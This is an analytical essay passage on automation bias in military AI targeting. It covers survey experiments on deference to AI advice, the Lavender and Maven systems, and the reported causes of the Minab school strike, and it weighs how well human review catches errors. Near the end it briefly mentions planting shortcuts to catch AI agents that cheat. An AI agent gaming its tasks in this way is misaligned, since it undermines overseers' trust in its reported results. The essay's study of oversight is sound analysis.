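Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft.

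In most rounds, participants then received advice, which the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. After AI advice, the estimated chance of a change was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The differences are modest, and the measure includes people who correctly accepted good advice, so it shows how much the advice influenced people, which is not quite the same as automation bias. When the adviser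 was described as extensively tested, people changed their answers more often for a human than for an AI, so some of the effect is ordinary deference to advice.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

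| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice when they received it (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Changed answer, adviser well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The 3.9 and 9.0 percent figures look low partly because about half of those trials had correct advice. The adjusted estimates, which also account for the cadets' greater accuracy in practice, better show what happens when a system is wrong. By those estimates, the cadets still followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The cadets paid attention to how well tested the adviser was, while the public barely distinguished between the two descriptions.

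Military training may explain the difference, but the study cannot establish this. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and the members of the public had answered three years before the cadets, when most people had not yet used a chatbot.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, and they call this algorithm aversion. That figure is probably misleading. Only about half of the advice was correct, so participants would have had to reject nine tenths of the correct advice. The number of these trials is also close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice. The count therefore seems to include people whose first answer already matched the advice and who had nothing to change.

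The survey took about 12 minutes, half the advice was wrong, and nobody's life depended on the answers. The experiment could understate automation bias in war, because an operator on a long shift with a usually reliable system has more reason to stop checking. It also did not test whether people would notice a danger when the system gave no warning.

### Target lists in Gaza

Israel's military has used software called Gospel and Lavender in Gaza to recommend targets and search databases of suspected combatants. In April 2024 the magazine +972 published an account based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They also said staff often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, even though staff knew that about 10 percent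 of the identifications were wrong.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also call the account of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect", citing a later Washington Post investigation. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike.

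The officers spoke anonymously, and a rule requiring independent examination does not show how long analysts took. Records of how long each review lasted and how many names analysts rejected would settle much of the dispute, but the military has not published any.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If analysts approved names without checking them, more time and better training might help. If commanders knowingly accepted a 10 percent error rate, even careful analysts would have approved many wrong names, because the rules allowed it. Commanders would then have to raise the threshold, as a sensor's owner does to reduce false alarms. Both could have happened, in different units or at different times.

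### Maven and the first day of the Iran war

The Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps military staff choose targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it before 2026 to match the performance of a targeting team from the 2003 Iraq war with only 20 people, where the earlier team had needed more than 2,000.

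In the Newsweek analysis *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports that American and Israeli forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. After a month the total was 13,000.

Twenty people working for 24 hours without a break could have spent about 29 minutes on each of the first 1,000 targets. The military has not said how many people reviewed the targets or when. Planners could have reviewed many of them in the weeks before the war, so nobody can infer from the pace of the strikes that each target got only minutes of attention. Early approval is also risky, because a site can change before the attack.

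The number of targets struck was also a poor measure of success. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". In July the American commander reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted the list of designated targets, yet in November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers.

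### The strike on the Minab school

One of the strikes on the first day hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor says it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. Other reports say at least 123 children died.

The Pentagon investigated the school strike in Iran but had not published its findings by 26 November. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). CNN reported the same month that military leaders had not yet ordered the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike (*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, 2026).

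Public knowledge of the findings comes mainly from officials involved in the investigation who spoke to Bloomberg in September, according to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV summarised the American reports in *五角大楼调查人员* (2026). Years before the war, American intelligence had listed the site as a military facility. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

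Some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about potential targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that the investigators also blamed cuts to the staff who worked on preventing civilian harm.

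The officials and Palantir each had an interest in placing the blame elsewhere, but their statements can both be true. The staff may have relied on Maven to check how old the record was while Palantir considered that the military's job, in which case nobody was responsible for it.

The same record could have misled planners without AI. In Kosovo, Haun bombed a barn because of genuine but outdated clues, and no software was involved. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which merely copies existing tasks can speed up this type of error. Suppose 1 percent of the records are out of date. A staff that attacks 20 targets a day will hit a wrong one about every five days and may find the fault after the first. If it attacks 1,000 a day, it will hit about ten wrong targets on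 the first day.

### What Minab can show about deception

The reported cause at Minab was outdated intelligence and over-reliance on software, not enemy deception. There is no report that Iran planted false information about the school or that Maven misread an image of it, so the case is not evidence that an enemy can fool Maven's image recognition with a decoy or an adversarial pattern.

The Minab case shows that a false description of a building could pass through the whole chain even though evidence against it was available. The same lack of checking might have let through a false record planted by an enemy. The case doesn't show how hard it would be to plant one, because the record was already in the American database.

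A competent deceiver would also try to make the other evidence support the lie. At Minab, anyone who compared the record with recent photographs would have had good reason to stop the attack. The same check might not expose a convincing dummy, because the dummy would appear in the new photographs too.

The F/A-18 shooting is more relevant to deception, although no enemy caused it either. A false radar track led to a launch, so an enemy who faked an equally convincing track might have got the same response.

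### When human review catches mistakes

Supporters of human review argue that people can recognise a mistake the software was not built to notice. The analysts who spotted the football pitch did that. The British inquiry thought that a Patriot crew with a better picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even without a working IFF.

Sceptics answer that review easily becomes a formality. Hawley writes that armed forces have claimed to meet the requirement for human control by providing little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". He thinks people are very poor at watching a system that almost always works and stepping in at the right moment. A general who asked for his help after the 2003 shootings described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

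People can also cause a disaster by rejecting a correct output. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Hawley accepts that close human supervision during a large missile attack could overwhelm the operators and let missiles through.

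The evidence supports the sceptics where reviewers have little time and see only what the machine shows them, but it supports human review where they have information from other sources. The Tornado and Minab cases suggest this, as does a 2025 research review by Romeo and Conti. Kahn and colleagues cite its finding that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the software's output and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow could increase misplaced trust.

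Training also appears to help if it includes hard cases. Hawley quotes the Defense Science Board's advice to train Patriot crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", and the Army later added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that crews still made similar mistakes in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script. He thought the courses were still too short and that crews changed jobs before becoming proficient.

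Reviewers also need accurate information about how reliable the system is. The West Point cadets used such information, but the Patriot crews never got it. Lewis most emphasizes checking the results after each strike, because otherwise an army cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

An army can also test its reviewers before anyone dies. It could add 20 targets it knows are wrong to a practice list of 1,000, much as Efroni planted shortcuts to catch cheating agents. A reviewer who approves 18 of the 20 provides little safeguard, even though someone who approved the whole list would be right up to 98 percent of the time.
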